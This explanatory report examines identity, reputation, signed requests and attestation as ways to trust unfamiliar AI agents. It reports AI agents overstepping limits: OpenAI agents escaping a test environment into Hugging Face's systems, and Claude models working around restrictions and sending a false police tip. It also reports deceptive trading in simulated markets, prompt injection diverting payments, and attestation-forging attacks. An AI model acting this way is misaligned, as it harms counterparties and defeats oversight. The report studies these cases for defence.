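# Persistent identity and reputation as a cheaper substitute for inspecting AI agents

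## Why checking every AI agent is costly, and what could replace the checks

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, messaging or running code, with limited human direction. Companies and individuals have begun to let such agents deal with one another, so each side has to decide whether to trust an agent it has not dealt with before. One way is inspection, which means testing the agent, reading its configuration or checking its work, before or during the interaction. The other is to rely on the agent's identity, which consists of a lasting identifier (a unique string that refers to the agent and to which others can attach information), signed statements about the agent, and its reputation, which is the information others use about past conduct under that identifier.

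Take a manufacturer whose purchasing agent needs 400 pump seals by Friday. An agent it has never dealt with answers on behalf of a supplier. The seals are in stock, it writes, they meet the specification, and the price holds if payment comes today. The manufacturer is the purchasing agent's principal, the organisation on whose behalf it acts. The supplier's agent has a principal too, and it has a deployer, the organisation that runs it, which may be the supplier or some software firm the supplier hired. The manufacturer is also the relying party, the one who must decide whether to deal with the other side's agent. (If the supplier worries about getting paid, it is a relying party as well.)

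This already happens on a small scale. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, with no human approving any deal, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees were colleagues who had to meet to hand over the goods, which probably kept everyone honest. The manufacturer can't rely on that. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect organisations' agents to meet unknown counterparties increasingly often. They treat public infrastructure with no central governing authority as a separate setting, where a single organisation's controls have the least reach.

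### Why the name of the model is not enough

The manufacturer can't judge a supplier's agent just by looking up how its language model scored in published tests, because the model is only one part of the agent. Reid and colleagues describe two other parts. The harness is the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back, and the scaffold supplies tools, memory and services. The manufacturer deals with an instance, which is one running copy with its own user, instructions and history, and two instances of the same model can behave very differently.

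In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much instructions alone can change the behavior of AI agents. They built simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents each and ran them for 30 simulated days. They then copied the markets, handed 20 of the agents in each copy to a model under test, and ran the copies for another simulated week. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals that the tested sellers committed to went through with the item missing or its condition overstated. When the same models were instructed to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it reached 55.5%. The goods were imaginary, so these rates may not carry over to real trade. Still, a buyer who knew only that a seller ran on GPT-5.4 would have known very little about the risk.

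Tools and memory matter too. An instance that can send payments can do damage that one limited to drafting emails cannot, and an instance with a long memory may act on something it read last month. An outsider can also take over an instance, usually by prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent reads as data and then obeys as a command. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this on buying agents in a simulated market by hiding false instructions in business descriptions. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the attack often diverted every payment to the cheating business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected. These are last year's models, and newer ones may resist better. But a hijacked instance keeps its model, deployer and name, so its identity alone doesn't show that it has been hijacked.

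### What inspection costs

How thoroughly someone can inspect an AI agent depends on their access to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, the inspector sends inputs and studies outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as its written reasoning. White-box access includes the model's weights, architecture and internal activity. Someone inspecting a stranger's purchasing agent has black-box access at best.

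Even black-box testing is costly, because an agent takes many steps on each task and calls the model at least once per step. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or a little under $2 per run. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, found June 2026 prices of $715 to $935 for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, depending on which of three frontier models was used. Each pass covers only one configuration, so a team that changes the prompt, scaffold or model has to pay for another, and the supplier can make such a change without telling anyone.

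A buyer of pump seals would not spend $700 to vet the supplier, so a smaller test is a fairer comparison. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median price of $0.44 per task on a customer-service benchmark, or $22 for all 50 tasks. At that price, $5 would buy eleven tasks. Even if the supplier's agent passed all eleven, the buyer could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that it fails nearly one time in four.

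Larger tests have the same weakness. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) compared two software agents on 48 shared tasks. One run cost $34.16 and the other $170.78. The more expensive one scored 14.6 percentage points higher, but the data were insufficient to show that the gap was more than luck. Repeating tests helps, but it is expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents must succeed consistently over eight runs. It estimates that repeating the $40,000 exercise eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

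These dollar figures may be unreliable. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from the logs and got $41.76 where the published figure was $489.29, a factor of 11.7, because of how the accounts treated reused prompts. Their estimates also leave out hosting, outside tools and human review, so the full bill for an inspection could be well above the model fees. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that capping the computation an agent may use changes its measured capability. An inspector who limits computation to save money may therefore underestimate what an agent can do, including how it can misbehave.

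Researchers have found ways to reduce testing. Srinivasan and Menzies tested a procedure that drops the weaker half of the candidates after each round. On the software benchmark, it met their selection target for 6.6% of the cost of testing everything, provided the tester knew each task's cost in advance. Shi and colleagues stop a run once its outcome looks settled, which saved 26% of the steps on the same family of tasks. Ndzomga keeps only tasks of middling difficulty, which removes 44% to 70% of them. Most of this is of limited use to a buyer who wants to know whether one unknown agent is good enough. Dropping the weaker half requires several candidates, and early stopping requires records of earlier runs on the same tasks. Ndzomga's shortened tests preserve the ranking of agents much better than they predict the absolute scores this buyer needs.

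Checking an agent also takes time. Kapoor and Stroebl cut their evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading it over hundreds of virtual machines, but that is still too slow for a purchase that two agents could settle in minutes. Deeper investigations take days. In one case, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

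That episode also shows how reluctant companies are to open up. Goyal and colleagues cite trade secrets and personal data as reasons, and point out that even ordinary query access can let an outsider copy a model or extract some of its training data. The problem is worse in a negotiation. The instructions of the agents in *Project Deal* drew on interviews about what each person would sell and for how much, so a buyer who could read them to check for dishonesty would also see the seller's bargaining position. More testing can sometimes make up for less access. When Goyal and colleagues simulated audits, extra queries and computing power helped more than inside access in measuring unfairness between groups. But inside access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had tampered with the answers, which is much closer to what the manufacturer worries about.

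Inspection takes little effort when the buyer can check the work directly. If an agent sells a piece of code, the buyer can run tests on it and doesn't need to care who wrote it. But a buyer of pump seals can measure them only once they arrive, and by then it has already paid.

### From identifiers to reputation

Much of this expense comes from repeated checks. Hugging Face complains that an AI company, an academic group, an audit organisation and a journalist may each pay for overlapping tests of the same models. Likewise, if a supplier's agent had a thousand customers, each might pay to test it. It would be far cheaper to check the agent once, or just keep a shared record of how it behaved, and let later buyers look up the result.

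For that to work, the buyer must know that a statement comes from its supposed author and concerns the agent in front of it. Plain text cannot prove either. In the *Magentic Marketplace* experiments, some businesses wrote invented awards and certifications into their descriptions, and the two small open models paid them more as a result. A digital signature solves part of the problem. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that this key signed exactly this message. If even one digit of the message changes, the check fails. A registry is a directory where a relying party can look up an identifier and find its public key, along with other information such as who runs the agent or whether its key is still valid. Together, the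 signature and registry establish which key-holder made the statement. They don't establish whether that key-holder is honest or competent, so somebody has to vouch for it or observe it over time.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, applied this approach to individual instances. Their ID is a container with an identifier and a set of attributes, such as test results, certifications or a link to past incidents. It works like an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance and incident history of that particular aircraft as well as to facts about its type. They argued that existing labels were inadequate because a user account distinguishes users but not the instances that one user runs, an access token for one online service cannot identify an instance to another service, and any attacker can copy a system's name. They recommended only limited experimentation,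 mainly where agents move money or contact real people, and wanted services to stay open to instances without an ID.

A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) made IDs one part of a larger scheme. Most safety research tries to change the agent itself. The paper argued that agents also need shared systems outside them, just as drivers need traffic lights and number plates as well as training. Besides IDs, the scheme included identity binding, which authenticates a legal person and links that person to an agent or its actions, and certification, which covers making, checking and withdrawing claims about an agent. Certification is useful because deployers can say what they like about their agents, and counterparties may have no way to assess those claims. Reputation was still marginal, and the paper raised the possibility of a registry of agent IDs or a system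 of reviews only in its research questions.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, makes reputation central to how AI agents should hand tasks to other agents. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task at hand, so an agent with an excellent record may still fall short for a dangerous task. The paper claims that higher trust lets the delegator spend less on monitoring and verification. Agents with little trust would work under mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while agents with a strong record would work with minimal intervention. Others would have to build this system, and how much monitoring a good record can safely replace is still an empirical question.

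### When identity is the cheaper choice

A simple inequality sets out the trade. Relying on identity costs less than a fresh check when

K/N + r + d × L < c

Here K is the fixed cost of the identity (registration, vetting and record-keeping), N is the number of interactions that share it, and r is the cost of each lookup. L is the loss if the deal goes wrong, and d is the added chance of that loss when the relying party trusts the name and skips the check. The cost of a fresh check is c.

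Suppose, for illustration, that an identity costs $2,000 and serves 10,000 interactions, a look-up costs one cent, a check costs $5, and skipping the check adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. For a purchase with $1,000 at risk, relying on reputation costs $0.20 + $0.01 + $0.10 = $0.31, far less than the check. With $100,000 at risk, the expected harm rises to $10 and the total to $10.21, so the buyer should pay for the check. The two options cost the same when $47,900 is at risk.

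The number of interactions matters as much as the size of the loss. With $1,000 at risk, a $2,000 identity becomes cheaper than the $5 check only after about 410 interactions. An agent discarded after a few dozen deals will never recover that expense. The rule also combines costs borne by different parties, since the deployer will usually pay most of K while the relying party pays c. A deployer may therefore decline to buy an identity that would save its customers money, unless it can recover the expense through its prices or extra sales.

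The quantity d is awkward because it depends on how good the check is. It is the difference between the risk that remains after trusting the name and the risk that remains after the check. Eleven trial tasks remove little risk, so skipping them adds little. An engineer who spent a day on the supplier's configuration would remove more, which raises both c and d. d probably also rises with the stakes, because a name trusted for $100,000 deals is more worth stealing than one trusted for $1,000 deals. The example therefore probably makes relying on the name look better than it is for the largest deals. A sensible buyer might trust names up to some value and inspect above it, which is roughly what the transaction caps of Tomašev and colleagues would do.

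### Informing and deterring

Reputation can lower d in two ways. It can help the relying party predict how an agent will behave. The supplier's agent has delivered what it promised 3,000 times, so it will probably do so again, and a buyer can avoid agents with bad records. Reputation can also deter misconduct if a good name brings in business, because whoever would lose that business has a reason to behave. Tomašev and colleagues describe both effects, calling reputation a predictive signal and a valuable asset. Chan and colleagues similarly wrote in 2025 that attributing an agent's actions to a legal entity can help establish trust and discourage misuse.

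A reputation can help predict an agent's behaviour and deter misconduct, but these two effects depend on different conditions. A track record helps with prediction only if the agent behind the name still resembles the one that earned it. It does so even when nobody fears losing the reputation, just as a machine's service history helps predict breakdowns. Deterrence requires someone who can foresee the loss of reputation, would suffer from it, and cannot easily start again under a new name. This may be the agent, if its behaviour responds to such consequences, but more often it will be the deployer or the principal, since a single instance may cease to exist when the deal closes.

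A supplier's record can lose its value as evidence while still deterring misconduct, or the reverse. If the supplier's deployer swaps in a new model tonight, 3,000 good deliveries become much weaker evidence of how the agent will behave tomorrow, yet the deployer has as much to lose as before. If the supplier plans to shut down next week, the record is still good evidence that its agent can fill an order, but the supplier no longer fears losing future customers. A hijacker who takes over the agent has no reason to protect its reputation, although the risk of hijacking gives the deployer a reason to guard the agent. Where deterrence is weak, a relying party can add occasional random checks or ask for a stake, which is money that the other side deposits in advance and forfeits if misconduct is proven.

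## What an agent identifier refers to and how it is checked

A buyer who finds 3,000 good deliveries under a supplier's name still needs to know what the name refers to. It could be the copy of the software now responding, the agent as configured by its deployer, the underlying model, a cryptographic key, or the deployer itself. A record can accumulate under any of these, but some will stay short and others will become outdated.

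| The identifier names | Record that can build up | What breaks the link between past and future behaviour | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instance | One session, or the life of one long-running copy | The copy stops, loses its memory or falls to an attacker | The user or deployer, at almost no cost |
| A configured agent | Deals, complaints and incidents across many instances | A new model, prompt or set of tools | The deployer |
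| A model version | Test results and incidents from everyone who uses it | Retraining or fine-tuning | The developer, or a deployer who switches models |
| A cryptographic key | Everything that anyone has signed with it | Theft or sharing of the key, or new software behind it | Whoever holds it, in seconds |
| A deployer | Contracts, complaints and lawsuits across all its agents | New owners, staff or policies | The owners, by founding another company |

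Longer records tend to be less relevant. If the supplier starts a fresh instance for each sale and deletes it afterwards, no instance has a record longer than one sale. The deployer's record may cover millions of interactions, most of them by agents that have nothing to do with pump seals. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a model version can't even distinguish two agents that run on it.

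That leaves the configured agent as the obvious thing to rate, but it is also the easiest to change unnoticed. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, because an attacker can inject a prompt, steal credentials or abuse a tool without touching the model. They also report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords that one program presents to another. If five agents share a key, the log can't show which one misbehaved.

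Chan and colleagues defined an instance in 2024 as roughly a single chat session with a single user. They also proposed tentative rules for cases where it is unclear what counts as one instance. A session that the user saves and reloads keeps its ID, since its history still helps to explain its behaviour. If the user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, the two branches get separate IDs with a link to their common ancestor. A system assembled from several instances gets a new ID that links to its parts. Users can avoid these links by pasting an old conversation into a new session. Detecting this would require comparing what users type across sessions, which Chan and colleagues would reserve for high-stakes uses.

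### One name through three updates

If the supplier's agent has made its 3,000 deliveries without a failure, a buyer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand deals, provided the agent stays the same and the next deal resembles the earlier ones.

Now the deployer replaces the model. The seals still come from the same warehouse on the same vans, so the part of the record that reflects stock and shipping is as reliable as before. The rest reflects work the old model did, such as reading specifications correctly and promising only dates the warehouse could meet. Chan and colleagues would record the change in the identifier, which has one part for the system and one for the instance. The system part changes when the model does, and a fine-tuned version gets a new system part that links back to the original.

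The buyer can then decide how much weight to give deliveries made before the model changed. If it ignores them, 40 clean deliveries by the new model rule out only failure rates above about 7%. If it counts each old delivery as a tenth of a new one, the limit falls to 0.9%. The one-tenth weight is a guess, and the right weight depends on how the two models differ.

A month later the deployer rewrites the prompt. The edit may matter more than the new model did, as the *BazaarBench* markets showed, or hardly at all if it only corrects the format of dates. An outsider sees the same name either way, and the deployer has good commercial reasons to keep the prompt private. The buyer has to trust the deployer's account of the change or obtain proof of what the agent is running, and such proof can only be partial.

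Finally, the deployer gives the agent tools to issue refunds and store customers' payment details. The agent's past deliveries are still decent evidence about how it handles deliveries, but not about how it will handle refunds or protect card numbers. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes an identifier that would make some such changes visible. Part of the identifier describes what the agent does, such as approving invoices. The agent can keep its identifier when it moves to another server, but if its issuer reclassifies it under another task, it counts as a new agent and needs a new identifier. A new model doing the same task could keep the old one.

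After three updates, the name, the warehouse and the deployer's interest in future sales are all unchanged. A rating system could store a date and version with every rating, so that buyers can ignore ratings from before the last change that matters to them. This assumes that deployers report versions honestly. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who registers a valid identifier, earns a high reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model.

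### Four conditions for trusting an ID

The buyer must also know that the ID belongs to the agent it is dealing with. Chan and colleagues gave four necessary conditions for this: the ID must be unchanged since its author created it, the author named on it must be the real one, it must belong to the instance the buyer is dealing with, and the buyer must trust the author.

Three attacks correspond to the first three conditions. Tampering means altering an ID on its way to the buyer, for example by deleting an incident from its history. TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web connections, prevents this. ID spoofing means writing a new ID under a reputable author's name. Authors can defend against spoofing by signing their IDs, and a trusted third party can confirm who owns the signing key.

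In instance spoofing, an attacker copies a genuine ID, including its signature, and attaches it to another agent. The signature still passes the check, so to prevent this the ID's author has to tie the ID to what the instance actually sends. Chan and colleagues suggested borrowing from C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements of origin to images and other content. An attacker could still copy the ID, but could not tie it to new messages without the author's key.

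Cryptography can't establish the fourth condition, trust in the author, and the paper left it aside. It also distinguished a verifiable ID from an accurate one, since an honest author can make mistakes or forget to update a page. When Chan and colleagues wrote in April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system. A signed link to that document would have passed every check even though the information was out of date.

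### How a signed request works

Several large companies now sign some of their agents' web traffic using a protocol called Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. Websites used to recognise automated visitors by their network address or by a line of text in which the visitor names its software. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), anyone can copy the text, and cloud companies share and reassign the addresses.

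*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies the current version. The agent's operator generates a private key and a matching public key. The operator gives the signing software access to the private key and publishes the public key in a file at an address it controls, usually a fixed location on its own web domain.

Whenever the agent contacts a site, the software signs a short list that includes the site's name, the address that leads to the public key, the signature's start and expiry times, and a fingerprint computed from the key. The signature and this information are sent with the request in three extra header fields.

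The site follows the address, downloads the file over an encrypted connection, finds the key with the right fingerprint and uses it to check the signature. It can then store the key so it doesn't have to download the file again for later requests. In most deployments, an intermediary such as Cloudflare does this for many sites.

The site has to store each key together with the address it came from. If it stored keys by fingerprint alone, an attacker could send a request under its own address so that the site learned its key. It could then send a second request that gave a respected company's address but carried the attacker's signature. The site would find a matching key and credit the second request to the company. The company could do nothing about it, because the site would never check the company's file.

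An expiry time limits how long a signature can be reused. A signature that covers only the site's name is valid for any page, action or content on that site until it expires, so anyone who sees one signed request can attach its signature to others. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, since it doesn't check whether a signature has been used before. Unless the manufacturer's agent also signs a digest of the order, an intermediary that handles the request could change 400 seals to 4,000 without invalidating the signature.

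The identifier is the address rather than the key, so an operator can publish a new key beside the old one, withdraw the old one later, and keep its record throughout. If a thief copies the key, the operator's only remedy is to delete it from the file, and each site will accept the stolen key until it refreshes its stored copy of the file.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key from that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major say that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature also may not identify a single agent. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs its browser traffic with a key for the whole service. Amazon plans to give customers separate keys, but until then a site that blocks this identifier because of one customer's agent also blocks every other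 customer's agents.

A missing signature proves little because signing is still inconsistent. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, but Google signs only some of its agent's traffic, calls the feature experimental and advises sites to keep address checks as their default. Rijo also reports that Meta began signing requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, but few of them carried a signature by the end of that month.

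### Standards, drafts and products in 2026

Web Bot Auth is in daily use but is not yet a standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An earlier version of Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, carried the usual notice that such drafts have no formal standing. An IETF working group adopted the project on 1 September 2026 and is now developing it, but has not approved it. The signature format it uses has been a published IETF specification since February 2024. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a description of an agent that gives its purpose, keys and expected request rate.

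The World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body, has already standardised decentralised identifiers (DIDs). The holder creates a DID from a public key, and anyone can use the DID to find a document with the holder's keys and contact points. Other parties can then issue verifiable credentials, which are signed claims about the holder. A testing firm could issue one to the supplier's agent, and the manufacturer could check the signature without calling the firm. Ramil and colleagues argue that this approach suits agents better than accounts from a central registrar, because people copy and retire agents quickly across platforms that don't trust one another. But DIDs are so easy to create that a cheat can make as many as it likes.

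Large computing systems already use workload identity, which names a running process. The main specification is SPIFFE, and an IETF working group called WIMSE is developing related standards. An issuing service checks properties of the process and gives it a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues rate workload identity the most mature option for authentication, and it can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of one agent. The certificate doesn't show which model is running or what the process will do next. Because the certificates expire quickly, they are better for tracing which copy did what than for building a reputation, unless the company links them to something more lasting.

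KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) combines some of these parts, using DIDs to name agents and credentials to record what a person has allowed an agent to do. The identity-checking company Vouched donated it to an industry group in March 2026, and the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes a specification still in development. The first of its three levels works with existing login systems, the second adds full DID checks and a way to revoke permission, and the third adds audit records that nobody can alter. A buyer who hears that an agent supports KYA-OS needs to know which level it supports. In early demonstrations, agents bought goods for consumers, and the merchant could verify the agent, the human buyer and the permission.

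Two individual IETF drafts, neither backed by a working group, propose permanent identities. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) computes an agent's ID from a signed founding document that also names its owner. Each action record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so deletions and alterations can be detected. An agent that changes owners gets a new ID. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) ties the identity to a security chip where one is available. The identity is never revoked, so both good and bad reputation stay attached to it. Agents without such a chip can join at a lower level of trust. These versions of the drafts were due to expire on 3 December 2026 (Hood) and 24 November 2026 (Drake) unless renewed.

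These schemes differ on when an agent stops being the same agent. In Web Bot Auth, the identity ends when the operator abandons the address, and in Hood's draft it ends when the owner changes. Rodriguez would start a new identity when the task or the organisation vouching for the agent changes, and Chan and colleagues would change the system identifier when the model changes. Drake would keep the same identity through all these changes. A permanent name may help to deter misconduct, since the operator can't easily shed it, but it may carry a record built up by earlier software. A service that merged ratings from several schemes would be combining records of different things.

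Official bodies had not resolved the disagreement by December 2026. In April, Otsuka and colleagues listed two efforts at NIST, the US standards agency. One is a concept paper that names five areas of focus but gives no guidance on implementation. The other is an AI Agent Standards Initiative that dates from February 2026. The IETF group responsible for OAuth, the protocol that lets people authorise one service to act for them on another, spent part of the autumn reconsidering its assumptions, partly because of agents. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) warns that a proposal does not become a standard just because the group discusses it.

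The IETF discussed the same problem at its November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a joint session where the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed whether an identifier names a piece of software or one instance of it. She reports no decision. Another session, on tracing what agents do on other people's behalf, was a preliminary meeting about what a possible working group should cover, and the IETF agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions. So a company choosing an identifier for its agents in December 2026 still has to decide for itself what the identifier should name.

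### Knowing who is knocking

Reyzelman (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Intent, Not Identity*, arguing that this work addresses the wrong question because the new identity layer will tell a website who is making a request but not whether to allow it. Meunier and Major largely concede this by leaving honesty and authorisation to the site's own policy. Flanagan adds that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it, and that a site can sometimes establish that an agent has permission without learning who gave it.

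The objection is correct about a single request from a stranger, but a site needs an identifier to build up a record of an agent's conduct or complain to anyone about it. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. One forum can block it, but it will continue on others. If every forum sees the same ID, their reports reach the same deployer, who can investigate and shut the agent down without anyone having to know what it intended. Flanagan likewise considers liability perhaps the strongest reason to identify agents.

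Attribution also carries risks. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker who misuses a forgeable ID could cause an innocent user to be accused, so investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. Flanagan worries more about privacy, because several services that recognise the same agent may be able to work out together that its user has a medical condition and is secretly applying for a new job. An identifier for the deployer reveals less than one for the instance, but it is less useful for tracing a particular mistake.

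Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) offers a real case for testing both positions. The company's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July incident, covered in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

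If this traffic had carried signatures under an Anthropic address and the police site had checked them, the signatures would not have shown that the tip was false. Anthropic's name might even have made the tip more credible, so a site that let reputable agents through would have been worse protected than one that treated all automated visitors alike. Reyzelman is right about prevention, except that a site can refuse all automated submissions to a form, and signatures make the openly automated ones easy to spot.

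A signature would have been more useful afterwards. The police would have known which company to contact on the day the tip arrived, and the two-month delay might have shrunk to a few days if somebody had looked at a message already marked as spam. To find the cause quickly, Anthropic would have needed a more specific identifier than its own name, because an address that all its agents share doesn't show which test run sent the tip. An instance ID could have led straight to the log.

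Even this benefit depends on how the signing works. A model that gets around restrictions might also send unsigned requests if it can, so the key should sit outside its control, for example in a gateway that all its traffic must pass through. The police also could not demand signatures from everyone, because a tip line has good reason to accept anonymous messages from people, and an unsigned agent could pass for a person.

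## Proving what an agent is running

An agent's signature stays valid when its deployer changes the model behind it, so the signature doesn't show which model is running. An attestation is a signed statement that someone or some device has checked a fact about an agent, such as the code it runs. Attestations let many buyers share one inspection. A testing firm examines the agent once, and the agent then proves to each buyer that it is still the version the firm examined.

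The savings depend on how often the agent changes. A $700 test costs seven cents per sale if the tested version makes 10,000 sales. A deployer that makes 500 sales a week and updates its agent every week would need a new test for each update, which raises the cost to $1.40 per sale.

### Proof from a chip

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory. Even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter a program running inside it.

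Before any sale, the testing firm computes a hash of the program it tested and publishes it as the approved value. A hash is a short fingerprint of the program, and changing a single character of the program changes the hash completely. When the deployer starts the agent, trusted firmware on the machine computes a hash of what it loads, called the measurement.

The manufacturer's purchasing agent then sends a random number it has never used before. The chip puts this number and the measurement into a short report and signs it with a private key that should never leave the chip. The purchasing agent checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker, looks for its own random number to rule out an old report, and compares the measurement with the approved value to detect an altered program.

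*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Intel's version, TDX, the measurement records the initial state of a protected virtual machine. So an agent that starts with approved code and loads new instructions an hour later keeps its approved measurement.

The buyer also needs to know that the attested machine is the one it is talking to. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None could guarantee that match, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The buyer might verify a genuine machine and then send its payment details to a different one. The flaw affects products including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

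Researchers have also broken the protection in the chips themselves. TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in October 2025, requires physical access to the server and defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). It broke Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP directly, and SC Media reports that the stolen attestation keys could also undermine Nvidia's protection for AI processors. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a demonstration in which the researchers forged an Intel attestation with meaningless measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside the scope of these protections, and AMD said it had no plans to mitigate them, according to The Hacker News (2025).

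Two more attacks followed in September 2026. De Meulemeester and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls a server's software and has had brief physical access can defeat Intel's TDX and Scalable SGX as well as AMD's SEV-SNP. On TDX, such an attacker can also forge attestations. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls this the first attack of its type to tamper with an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading its data. XCA's *Mior* (2026), from a project that publishes attacks on AMD's protections, describes how researchers forged valid SEV-SNP attestations with software alone, so the chipmakers' exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover it.

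The exclusion is fairly reasonable for a company that runs its own programs in a well-guarded data centre, but much less so for a buyer checking a stranger's agent, because the stranger may own the machine and have full physical access to it. A cautious buyer could accept attestations only from machines hosted by a large cloud company, but it would then need separate evidence of where the machine is.

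### Proof from transcripts and mathematics

Many deployers run only a small program that sends prompts to a model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and acts on the replies. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check such an agent even when whoever controls the machine running the program is dishonest.

Each agent gets an Agent Identity Document that lists the model, the tools, hashes of the code that builds requests and reads replies, and a method of verifying each part. The agent's ID is a hash of the whole document, so if the deployer lists another model, or even one new tool, the ID changes and the agent has to start a new record.

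The usual way to prove which model an agent is running is a Web Proof. An independent notary helps set up the encrypted connection between the deployer's machine and the model provider, and neither the notary nor the deployer can complete it alone. The notary can't read the messages, but it signs a sealed fingerprint of them. The deployer can later show a buyer the model's reply while hiding its password and any private prompt, and the buyer can check that the visible part matches what the notary signed. A verifiable execution trace is a collection of these proofs, one for each model or tool call behind a decision.

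Grigor and colleagues timed Web Proofs on short messages to five models. The first message took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as an ordinary call. The 32nd took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long, because every request repeats the whole conversation and the proof has to cover all of it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary call took 1.8 seconds, the first call with a proof took 2.5 seconds and the 32nd took 6.6 seconds. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below threefold, but four of the five models had exceeded that by message 32. Summarising older messages should help, though they didn't measure by how much.

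A faster option sends the messages through a TEE, which attests to what it forwards. This added at most about 20% overhead, but the TEE handles readable text, so an attacker who broke the chip's security could read it. Grigor and colleagues combined both methods in a trading agent. They used a TEE for public market data and Web Proofs for the model's decisions, which took 5.8 seconds each on average over 20 runs.

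The paper supports its security claims with argument alone, and it acknowledges gaps in that argument. Buyers must trust the notary and the model provider. The scheme has no protection against replay, so a deployer can present an old proof again. A deployer can also run the agent several times and show only the answer it prefers.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, also try to prove that the agent's own program ran correctly. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show this without revealing the program's private inputs. A hash of the program is part of the agent's identity, so a thief who steals the signing key but runs different code should be unable to produce a valid proof. Each proof also includes a check of the one before it, which should prevent anyone from dropping or reordering steps.

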